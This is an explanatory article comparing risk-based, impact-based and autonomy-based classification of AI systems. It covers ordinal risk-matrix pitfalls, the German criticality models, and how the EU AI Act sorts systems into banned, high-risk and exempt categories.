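# Risk-Based and Impact-Based Classification of AI Systems, Compared with Classification by Autonomy

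## What it means to classify an AI system

Classifying AI systems means sorting them into groups so that a government, company or research team can decide which rules or safeguards apply to each one. Legislators use the groups to decide which products need checks before sale, and companies use them to choose which projects go to a review board. Classification schemes differ mainly in what they sort by. Some sort by risk, meaning how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Others sort by impact, meaning the effect a system has on people's rights, health or livelihood. A third type sorts by autonomy, meaning the extent to which a system runs without a human.

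CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes classification as choosing observable characteristics of AI systems, such as autonomy or impact, defining a set of labels for each, and giving every system one label per characteristic. The label matters because it determines which duties apply. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that the requirements for a system under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, depend on its level of risk, and that the great majority of applications face minimal rules or none.

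Without a classification, every program that uses AI would be treated the same way. A computer game would need the paperwork suited to a diagnostic tool, or the diagnostic tool would get only the light oversight suited to a game. A scheme is overinclusive if it covers systems that need no extra control and underinclusive if it misses systems that do, and a badly drawn scheme can easily be both. Companies have trouble classifying AI systems even when no law applies. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier interviews with managers and software developers to report that organisations often cannot list the AI systems they build or use, because they have no procedure for deciding which systems belong on the list.

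### The basic terms

An AI system is software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, together with the setting in which people use it. The part about inference follows the legal definition in the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition here also includes the setting because the same software can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

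EU law requires an AI system to operate with some level of autonomy, but the required level is low. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, a program still qualifies if a person has to type in every input, as long as it generates an output that no human exactly specified. EU law therefore uses autonomy first of all as a condition for counting as an AI system. Nearly everything that people call AI meets this condition, so it does little to distinguish one AI system from another.

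An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment, usually through software tools, to carry out a request. A chatbot that only drafts refund letters becomes an agent when it can also issue the refunds through payment software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also distinguishes agents by their capacity to change something outside the system by using tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for systems of several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision.

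Autonomy is the extent to which a system's makers designed it to operate without human involvement. It is distinct from capability. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone but can do very little, while a language model that could draft a merger contract may act only when a lawyer prompts it. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that legal definitions of agentic AI consistently fail to separate what a model can do from how its developers have built the agent around it.

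Risk is a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, which is also the Act's definition. Impact is the effect on people's rights, health, livelihood or other things they value, whether or not anyone attaches a probability to it. An example for each sorting variable:

- **Autonomy:** a program that buys shares on its own ranks above one that suggests trades to a broker.
- **Risk:** a filter for job applications ranks above a film recommender, because a wrong result is plausible and costs the rejected applicant a good deal.
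- **Impact:** a program that decides housing benefit ranks near the top, because a wrong refusal can cost a family its home, however rarely that happens.

Impact is roughly the severity component of risk, so risk-based and impact-based schemes often agree. They are most likely to differ when a harm is severe but very improbable.

Most schemes then divide their variable into tiers, ordered classes that each carry a set of duties or safeguards. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A firm that sells applicant-screening software is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for itself is both.

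The provider also influences the classification by specifying the system's intended purpose, which is the use described in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The Commission's guidelines distinguish this purpose from the system's internal objectives. For example, a corporate assistant's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with particular tasks. Two products with identical objectives can therefore be placed in different tiers because their documentation differs. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definitions of AI system, risk, provider, deployer or intended purpose.

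### Where the variables disagree

A spam filter is about as autonomous as everyday software gets, since it sorts each message without anyone approving the individual decisions. The Commission's guidelines use it as a standard example of an AI system. Yet the Council of the EU lists spam filters in the lowest of the Act's four risk levels, because an error usually means a missed message.

A tool that reads a court file, identifies the applicable law and drafts a judgment has no power to act. The judge can discard the draft, and under *Recital 61* of the Act a human must make the final decision. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, nonetheless puts such a tool in the high-risk class. The tool is less autonomous than the spam filter but ranks above it by risk or impact.

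Human involvement can still affect the stakes. A judge with a hundred small claims to clear may sign whatever a drafting tool produces, in which case the tool effectively decides the claims. The Commission reasons partly this way when it refuses to exempt a drafting tool for small claims, because the tool is so close to the decision and affects it. The refusal rests on the tool's influence over the outcome, which a scale that records only who takes the final step does not measure. Under the guidelines, providers should also consider the level of autonomy when they plan human oversight, the arrangements by which a person can monitor, approve, correct or stop what a system does. Here autonomy affects the choice of safeguards after the tier is settled.

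The court examples also show a mismatch between a system's risk class and its actual consequences. A system that transcribes hearings falls outside the high-risk class because the legal category covers interpretation of facts or law, even though the Commission accepts that errors in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. Software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload also falls outside the class. In practice, a risk-based law classifies systems by listed purposes, which are an imperfect proxy for risk.

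### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

Jakob Mökander, Margi Sheth, David Watson and Luciano Floridi reviewed the literature for ways an organisation could classify AI systems to decide where its AI rules apply. They found three basic models and judged them against three criteria.

On their account, a good classification is first of all *fit for purpose*, meaning it is neither overinclusive nor underinclusive given what the rules are for. It is also *simple and clear*, so that people without expert knowledge can apply it easily, ideally by checking conditions that a system either meets or does not. Finally, it is *stable over time*, which rules out features that the next few years of research will make obsolete.

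**The Switch** is binary. A system counts as AI if it meets every requirement on a short list, and otherwise it does not. One example is a definition from the IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards, which requires autonomy and the ability to adapt to context. This excludes, for instance, a non-adaptive expert system that arranges information for a human decision-maker. The EU's definition is also a Switch, but its requirements differ. It makes adaptation after deployment optional, and the Commission's guidelines give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as examples of AI systems. One of these early diagnostic programs could therefore meet the EU's definition but not the IEEE's.

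**The Ladder** has ordered levels of risk, and the interventions become more far-reaching as the potential for harm grows. The paper illustrates it with a German proposal that has five levels, ranging from no special measures to a ban. According to the paper, assigning each use to a level is difficult because exact probabilities are seldom known and the people doing it have interests of their own. Executives under pressure to cut costs may prefer that fewer risks be flagged, and a project manager may prefer to deal with a problem quietly if escalating it could end the project.

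**The Matrix** classifies AI systems along several dimensions at once. The OECD's framework, for example, uses a system's context, data, model and task. This approach can distinguish a critical setting, such as a hospital, from non-critical software used there, such as time tracking. But it is complex, because the dimensions overlap and affect one another.

| Model | Fit for purpose | Simple and clear | Stable over time |
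|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Weak: a single line across a continuum tends to take in too much or too little | Strong: a few yes-or-no questions | Depends on the requirements: capabilities last, named techniques date |
| Ladder | Strong: considers the harms of each use | Weaker: needs a risk assessment first | Strong: does not depend on the technology |
| Matrix | Strong for choosing precautions, weaker for settling which systems the rules cover | Weak: takes a lot of staff time | Weak: many of its categories will change |

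Mökander and colleagues conclude that the criteria trade off against each other, and that the right choice depends on the rules attached. A crude Switch can work if a flexible process behind it escalates only the cases that need more scrutiny. They argue for these conclusions but did not test how people fare with each model. The Ladder's high rating for fitness seems a little generous because it assumes an informed and candid assessment, and their own remarks about incentives suggest that organisations may not always provide one.

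A Switch is a Ladder with two rungs, and a Ladder is a Matrix with one dimension. Organisations can also combine the models, as the EU does. The article, first published in a journal in 2023, discusses the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, but the Act in force has the same structure. It uses a Switch to determine what counts as an AI system, then a Ladder to sort the systems that qualify.

Autonomy is one of the two features on which the IEEE's Switch relies. The paper acknowledges that autonomy comes in degrees, but does not assess ordered scales of autonomy as a separate class. Such a scale has the form of a Ladder with levels of autonomy as its rungs, but at least the Ladder's mark for fitness should not be carried over to it. The Ladder received that mark because its rungs follow potential harm, and the spam filter and the judge's drafting tool show that autonomy need not follow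 harm. An autonomy scale might do better or worse than the Ladder on simplicity, because it requires no forecast of harm but does require knowledge of how the system works and what the humans around it actually do.

### Model, system, use and action

Schemes also differ in what they classify. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, propose that a *model* consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that a *system* is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI system and related terms and 43 of AI model. The Act likewise defines AI system and general-purpose model (a model that can perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many different systems), but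 not model in general. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the Act mainly regulates systems, and that general-purpose models are the only ones it regulates as models.

The boundary between model and system determines who has which obligations. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court's conviction of the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, for producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the behaviour. In Italy, by contrast, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the service but may have left the data embedded in the model.

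One AI system can have several *uses*, and each can be classified differently. The same language model could tell visitors to a court's website which documents they need, summarize a judgment for the press, or draft the judgment. In the Commission's examples, only the drafting is high-risk. Classifying by use ties the rules to how a system affects people, but it works less well for a product that its provider sells without a particular use in mind.

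The narrowest level of classification is the single *action*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyzes millions of interactions between people and agents at this level, examining how much autonomy people grant and whether the agents' actions are risky. An agent that manages a mailbox may label a hundred messages, which its owner can undo, and then send one reply to a customer, which cannot be taken back. If each action is classified separately, the deployer can require approval for the reply alone, rather than rely on a classification of the whole system that has to average over both kinds of action.

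Sorting actions has limits too. A regulator who wants checks before a product goes on sale cannot sort its actions, because the product has not taken any yet. Steps that look harmless individually can also be harmful together. The Commission faces a small-scale version of this problem with court software for repetitive cases. One such system extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar rulings and suggests text for the decision. The extraction could qualify for an exemption on its own, but the Commission assesses the parts together because their joint output may shape the ruling.

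## How risk is estimated and divided into levels

A risk-based scheme assigns an AI system to a tier based on a description of the system. An assessor lists the harms the system could cause, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and combines the estimates into a single measure. Someone then divides that measure into tiers and attaches duties to each. A legislature can do all of this once for everyone, or leave part of it to the companies that build and use the systems.

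### From a list of harms to a tier

Estimating risk starts with naming the possible harms, and checklists can help. The table in Microsoft's *Harms modeling* lists types such as emotional distress, lost opportunities, loss of privacy and manipulation, with columns for the severity, scale, probability and frequency of each. But an important harm may be missing from every list. In *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a proposal written for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, Krafft and Zweig (2019) give the example of airline seating software. In one survey, 35% of Ryanair customers who had not paid extra sat apart from their group, against an average of 18% across airlines. This seemed only an annoyance until a Royal Aeronautical Society study of evacuations found that separated families move towards each other in an emergency, sometimes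 against the flow to the exits, which can slow everyone's escape.

Estimates of likelihood often come from test results, which hold only for people like those in the test. Krafft and Zweig describe diagnostic software from the Canadian company Winterlight Labs that learned to treat pauses in speech as a sign of Alzheimer's disease. It did well on the original data, which came from native English speakers with a particular dialect. Later it wrongly flagged people who paused because they knew the language or dialect less well.

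The standard way to combine the two estimates is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

If there are several harms, the assessor adds the products. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a housing association uses software to screen 10,000 rental applications a year.

| Harm | Probability | Severity | Expected harm per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection | 2% per application | €3,000 | €60.00 |
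| Late answer | 10% per application | €20 | €2.00 |
| Leak of the year's files | 0.1% per year | €5,000,000 | €0.50 |

The total is €62.50 per application, or €625,000 a year. Suppose also that the scheme has a lower tier for anything under €5 per application, a middle tier up to €50 and an upper tier above that. The software falls in the upper tier, so the association might have to pay for an independent test before using it.

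The boundaries between risk levels depend on the regulator's aim, not on the risk calculation alone. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) lists four possible aims for a regulator: to eliminate all risk, to reduce it to an acceptable level, to reduce it until the costs become unbearable, or to balance the reduction against its cost. A risk estimated at €62.50 could be intolerable under the first aim and unremarkable under the last.

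### The German five-level pyramid

Mökander and colleagues illustrate the Ladder with a five-level proposal from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government. The commission began work in 2018 and released the summary of its opinion in October 2019, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Germany opinion of the data ethics commission* (2020). It ranks systems by "criticality", its term for risk. Severity depends on which rights are at stake, how badly individuals suffer, how many suffer, and how much society as a whole loses, which may be much more than the sum of the individual losses.

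| Level | Potential for harm | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures; ordinary product quality rules apply |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisors or checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | In addition, possibly approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | In addition, possibly a live interface through which supervisors can watch the system at all times |
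| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

The commission also has a rough scale of autonomy. It distinguishes decisions in which a person uses information from an algorithm, decisions in which the algorithm's output restricts the person's real freedom to choose, and decisions that take effect with no human involved in the individual case. The commission treats the algorithm's role as a factor in the likelihood of harm, along with the decision's complexity and whether its effects are reversible, but it does not build the pyramid on the autonomy scale.

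The pyramid is much more specific about the consequences of each level than about how to assign a system to one. The commission sets no thresholds and asks the legislature to develop the assessment criteria, so two careful people could easily disagree about whether the housing software belongs on level 2 or level 3. The pyramid's concept of criticality also underlies the EU's proposal for the AI Act, according to the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme.

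### Potential harm and dependence on the decision

Krafft and Zweig use two axes. The horizontal axis is the potential harm from wrong decisions, including harm to society beyond the sum of individual harms. In the 2019 original, the vertical axis is the possibility of re-evaluation, meaning what people can do about a wrong decision. A shopper who gets poor recommendations can go to another shop. Taxpayers can't switch tax offices, but in the German states that have automated the checking of annual wage tax returns, they can object and have a human official review the decision. Krafft and Zweig therefore treat the state's monopoly as less serious than it would otherwise be.

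The AI Ethics Impact Group adopted the matrix in a report published by the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020), which also proposes an ethics label for AI systems. The group's vertical axis is the affected person's *dependence on the decision*, and it has three components:

- *Control* is whether a person meaningfully filters what the system does before it takes effect.
- *Switchability* is whether people can change to another system or avoid the decision altogether.
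- *Redress* is whether they can challenge or correct the decision, and how long that takes.

The two versions therefore treat human involvement differently. In the original axis, the human is a reviewer who can correct a decision afterwards. The 2020 version keeps that role under redress and adds control by a human who stands between the output and its effect, which is close to what an autonomy scale measures. But control is only one of three components on one of two axes, so a fully automated tax assessment that is easy to appeal could rank as less risky than a decision that an official signs and nobody can contest.

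The control axis describes how exposed people are if the system makes a mistake. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that adding a human would make anyone safer. The group's example of a machine acting without a human is the emergency shutdown of a nuclear power station, which engineers presumably automate because people may react too slowly.

Both versions have five classes. Class 0 carries no standing duties, though a suspicion of harm can lead to an investigation. From class 1 up, operators must let outsiders test the system as a black box, by feeding in inputs and observing outputs, and must explain how the system fits into the wider decision. In class 2, they must also disclose the input data to an audience the regulator chooses and make their quality claims verifiable. In class 3, a panel of experts must be able to check everything within a reasonable time. For class 4, Krafft and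 Zweig would still permit a learning system if its overall benefit were provably large enough, while the 2020 report recommends a ban and gives autonomous weapons as an example. A developer can avoid the ban by redesigning the system to reduce the potential harm or the dependence.

The same recommendation algorithm can be placed almost anywhere on the matrix, depending on its use. It belongs near the harmless corner if it chooses clothing advertisements, and near the opposite corner if it controls access to medicines. Placement also depends on who makes the judgment. Krafft and Zweig put China's planned citizen score in the most dangerous corner, but expect that the Chinese government would place it much further left because the government believes the score greatly benefits society. They suggest a workshop in which all the important parties debate the placement until they largely agree.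 This makes the disagreement visible, but the result will depend on who takes part.

The approach remains in use. Denkfabrik BMAS's *Guidelines for the use of AI in the administrative work* of German employment and social services include steps for determining dependence and a position on a criticality matrix. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, planned to publish a tool with the same two axes in 2026. The tool's horizontal axis combines the extent of damage with its probability.

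### Scores that cannot be multiplied

Few assessors have figures like those in the housing example, so they usually use ranks. *Appendix 1 harm benefit category tables*, from SCSP, a US policy organisation, assigns a 5 to an AI system that carries clear risks of physical harm and a 1 if the risk is minimal. Ranks can also be expressed in words. The scale for discrimination in the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* runs from "negligible instances" to major harm across several communities.

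Ranks like these are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication has no meaning on such a scale, although risk assessors routinely do it. The choice of numbers can even reverse the order of two risks when the assessor's judgements stay the same. For example, one harm might have very high likelihood and very low severity, and another medium likelihood and low severity. Numbered from 1 to 5, the first scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second 3 × 2 = 6, so the second looks worse. Krisper also lists a common numbering that doubles at each step, from 1 to 16. On that scale the first scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the second 4 × 2 = 8, so the first looks worse.

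An ordinary risk matrix is a table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each cell, so users don't have to multiply likelihood by severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these tables and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%.

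Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which a US military standard ranks two faults in the wrong order. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first fault is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Over a week, the first fault spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

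A better-drawn table would not remove the problem. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that points with the same product of probability and severity lie on a curve, while the cells of a table have straight sides, so some cells must mix larger and smaller risks. Cox set out three minimum conditions for a sensible table: every top-priority risk should exceed every bottom-priority one, a small change should not take a risk straight from bottom to top, and equal risks should get equal ratings at the two extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three table with three colours meets these conditions: the low-probability row and the low-severity column are green, the cell where both are high is red, and the rest are yellow.

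Even this colouring can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. If both scales run from 0 to 1, with cuts at one third and two thirds, a risk with probability 0.32 and severity 0.98 is green, while a risk with 0.35 on both scales is yellow. Yet multiplying probability by severity gives about 0.31 for the green risk and 0.12 for the yellow one. The colouring also makes every low-probability risk green, however severe the harm.

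Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than random ranking when severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones frequent. How often this happens in practice depends on the mix of risks, which can't be determined from his theorem. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, still finds matrices very effective for getting quick results in a facilitated workshop. Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, found that matrices are widely used for public warnings, sometimes with perverse results, and proposed a fix based on probabilistic forecasts. The assessor of a new AI system usually lacks the long records that weather services use to make forecasts.

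Cox's proofs do not apply directly to the Krafft and Zweig matrix, because dependence is not a probability and nobody claims that risk there is the product of the two axes. The proofs therefore cannot be used to show that the matrix misranks risks, but there is also no independent number to check its rankings against.

### Boundaries, unknowns and averages

The housing software's total of €62.50 puts it in the upper tier. If wrongful rejections occur in 1.5% of cases instead of 2%, the total falls to €47.50 and the software drops to the middle tier. A few hundred test applications would hardly be enough to distinguish those two rates, yet only the higher rate requires an independent test.

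This gives the assessor a reason to score low. Krisper describes the same incentive in car safety, where engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and how well people can control the situation, then add up the ranks. Lowering one borderline score can move a product from the strictest class to the next and halve the development effort. One exposure rank covers situations that occur a few times a year and the next covers those that occur once a month or more, so an engineer could put a situation that occurs every two months in either. Talbot, who defends risk matrices, also warns that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

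Some probabilities cannot be estimated. Ebers distinguishes risks, which have known odds, from uncertainties that nobody can quantify and from harms that nobody has thought of. An assessor who rates an unknown probability as "low" offers reassurance without evidence. The probability of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers study their options before they choose, so methods designed for engineered systems do not transfer to them in general. The argument seems to apply equally to people who look for ways to abuse an AI system, since they may infer weak defences from a published estimate that one route is unlikely.

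A possible catastrophe can also have little effect on an average. The leak in the housing example would cost €5 million, eight times the expected harm of a whole year, but it accounts for just 50 cents of the €62.50. If the probability of a leak doubled, the total would rise only to €63. The 2020 Bertelsmann Stiftung report rejects simple multiplication for this reason, arguing that it would equate going out without an umbrella before a storm with a nuclear accident. That comparison is arithmetically wrong, because the product for the accident could easily be thousands of times larger. The report's better argument is that some damage would threaten society's ability to act at all, which no number of good years could make up for.

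Harm spread thinly over many people causes the opposite difficulty. If a shop's pricing software overcharges five million customers by €2 each, the harm per person falls in the lowest tier, but the total is €10 million, sixteen times the annual figure for the housing software. Sorting by totals would fix this case, but a system that ruins three people could then rank below one that costs millions of people about €2 each. Some harms do not appear in either the per-person or the total figure. Krafft and Zweig give the example of an automatic filter that blocks uploads for suspected copyright infringement, which may deprive the public of an open forum even though each user loses only a comment or a picture.

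### Ranges, scenarios and fixed lists

Krisper proposes replacing ranks with estimated ranges of real quantities. A computer draws values from those ranges many times, and the results form a curve showing the probability of exceeding each size of loss. The €5 million leak would appear at the far end of the curve. This method avoids arithmetic on ordinal ranks and partly solves the problem with averages, but someone still has to supply ranges they can defend.

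In scenario-based assessment, the assessor describes concrete situations and estimates the risk in each, instead of rating a whole field of application such as tenant screening. Ebers cites one such method, which Claudio Novelli and colleagues proposed for the AI Act. In one scenario, a landlord with forty flats might use screening software to sort applications but still read every file. In another, an association that owns most of the affordable housing in a city might let the software reject people automatically. A rule strict enough for the second would be excessive for the first. The method handles context much better than a single score does, and its assumptions are easier to challenge because they are written into the scenarios. It also takes more work, and a company that chooses its own scenarios can choose mild ones.

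The other reply is for the legislature, instead of companies, to judge the risk of each use in advance and publish a list, as the EU does for high-risk systems. A provider then mostly has to check whether its product is on the list, which requires no probabilities and leaves less room for scoring risk in its own favour. Ebers, whose research had support from a technology industry association, objects that the EU drew up its categories with limited empirical evidence and too little attention to benefits, so the Act regulates some uses too heavily and others too lightly. A list also cannot cover uses that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote it. And some case-by-case judgement remains, because the EU lets providers of some listed systems document that theirs are not high-risk, and those providers have an interest in reaching that conclusion.

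## The EU AI Act's risk categories

Because legislators judged the risks in advance, a provider finds its tier under the EU AI Act by working through a series of legal questions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows the outcome as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The questions come in roughly this order:

1. Is the product an AI system?
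2. Does the Act ban the practice?
3. Is the system a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside check?
4. Does its intended purpose include a use on the Act's list?
5. If so, does the provider qualify for an exemption?
6. Do transparency duties apply?

Suppose a company sells hiring software that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and answers their questions by chat. The software is an AI system under the Act because it infers the ranking from the CVs. A filter that rejects everyone without a degree is not an AI system, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote in full. The Act therefore does not apply to the filter, however many people it excludes.

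### Banned practices

Article 5 contains the bans, which the Commission counts as nine practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
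- live remote biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material

Many of these bans have exceptions, and a system allowed under an exception is usually classed as high-risk. For instance, an employer may not use software that reads its staff's emotions from their faces unless the purpose is medical or related to safety, in which case the software is legal but high-risk. Police may use live face recognition to look for missing people or to prevent a terrorist attack, and those systems are high-risk too.

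The newest ban covers intimate images and abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it to the Act in July, and it has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system made to generate such material, or by selling an ordinary image generator without reasonable measures to prevent such images if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes. Deployers break it only if they use a system to generate such material.

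Most of the Act's other categories depend on what the provider says a system is for. Whether this ban applies can depend on how the system behaves and how good its safeguards are, so an image generator can move in or out of the banned category when its provider changes the filters. This is closer to a risk assessment than most of the Act's classification.

### Regulated products and their safety components

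Article 6(1) covers AI in physical products, such as medical devices and lifts, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess the product and the system is either the product itself or a safety component of it. A typical example is an AI component that guides a surgical robot.

Under the amended Act's new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless a malfunction would be dangerous. A program that detects a hand in a closing lift door would qualify, but one that sends lifts to the busiest floors normally would not. Software that adjusts a gas boiler to save fuel would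 qualify, despite having no safety purpose, if a fault could fill the house with carbon monoxide.

This route relies on older product law to estimate risk. If the product law never requires an outside assessment for a type of product, the AI inside it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), whatever the AI does. The amendments also exclude products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Other product laws require an outside assessment but let manufacturers who follow official standards choose a procedure without one. That option does not remove the AI from the high-risk tier. Under the amended Act, manufacturers can still use it for a product that contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering the Act's own requirements.

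A product's category under the Act can change while its risk stays the same. In July 2026 legislators moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply. Parliament and Council cited the need for simpler rules as one reason. They also told the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. If the Commission does this well, factory robots will have to meet similar requirements under that law.

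The hiring software is not part of any regulated product, so its provider goes on to the list of uses.

### Listed uses

Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

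Only certain uses within each area are high-risk. Recruitment is one of them, so the hiring software is on the list.

The most detailed guide to this tier is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines would not be binding even in final form, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They contain hundreds of paragraphs of explanation and examples, many of them about systems that fall just outside the list.

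Credit scoring is on the high-risk list only when it concerns natural persons (individual people), so a system that scores companies by their balance sheets is not high-risk. According to the European Commission, neither is a system that a bank uses to assess the owner who backs a company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The law enforcement category does not cover an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering, because the firm is meeting its own legal duties and not acting on behalf of the police.

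Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it is high-risk. An automated border gate can compare a traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport without being high-risk. If it also checks the face against a criminal database, it becomes a remote identification system and is high-risk. A camera system that recognises a fugitive's walk from a stored profile is high-risk, but one that follows a person in a red scarf is not, because a scarf is not biometric data. This distinction makes some sense because people can take off a scarf but cannot easily change how they walk, although both systems follow someone through a crowd.

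Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list. The Commission reasons that a system's purpose is the same whether or not a person takes part in the decision. The list therefore covers hiring software that leaves every decision to a recruiter as well as software that sends rejections by itself. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier by having a manager sign off on its decisions, and the tier itself requires human oversight.

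Under the 2020 version of the German matrix, a recruiter who meaningfully filters the results would count somewhat in the system's favor. The EU's approach does not consider this at this stage, so a company can't improve its product's classification by building in a real check. But regulators can assign a product to a tier without finding out whether thousands of recruiters really read the files.

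### The exemption and its limits

Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter, exempts a listed system from the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption does not cover regulated products. A provider has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below are based on the Commission's draft.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
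|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a finished report | Replaces the result with a substantially different one |
| It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them | Compares completed benefit checks with past ones for quality control | Derives criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
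| It prepares for an assessment | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommends how to decide the applicant's case |

The preparatory condition covers only work done before the assessment starts, while a narrow procedural task can also be done during it. The condition on patterns allows a system more influence than the others. For example, a system that checks a teacher's grades may point out that one essay got an unusually low mark, and the teacher may then change the mark. But the teacher must already have finished grading, and a person must properly review the flagged essay before the mark changes, so the system has to give details of the discrepancy.

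At this stage, human involvement can serve only as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves something a person has finished. If the hiring software only converted CVs into a common format for recruiters to read, the provider could cite the recruiters' work to show that the task was narrow. But if the software ranks the applicants, the recruiters' involvement does not support that claim, because the ranking is already a judgement about each person.

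The European Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that meets one of them may be exempt even though some risk remains, with no separate assessment of how much harm it could do. The phrase "materially influence" still affects how the conditions are interpreted, so a provider cannot rely on the label "preparatory" if the output shapes the decision in practice.

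A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it may involve no judgement about them. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and container number does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

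In the Commission's recruitment example, a company uses AI to find departures from its usual hiring decisions, a use that could qualify for an exemption under the condition on patterns. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exemption is not available, even though the system profiles recruiters rather than applicants. The rule against exempting systems that profile people probably leaves little room for exemptions in areas such as credit scoring, where most systems are meant to evaluate a person.

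The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Before putting the system on the market, it must document the intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. It must give this documentation to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. If an authority disagrees, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. It can also penalize the provider for misclassifying the system to get around them.

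The July 2026 amendments simplified registration. Providers no longer have to briefly summarize their reasons for claiming an exemption, although they still have to name the condition they rely on. The Commission encourages companies that buy AI systems to check the database, but they will now learn less from it. Providers save money when they conclude that an exemption applies, and the change makes it harder for outsiders to notice weak reasoning.

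### Agents and general-purpose systems

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into harmless-looking parts. For example, the hiring software could be rebuilt as an agent with separate components that open attachments, convert CVs into a table, rank the applicants and send out invitations. The component that converts CVs would probably qualify for the exemption if sold alone. Under the Commission's draft, however, linked components count as one system if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The whole agent, including the CV converter, would then be high-risk.

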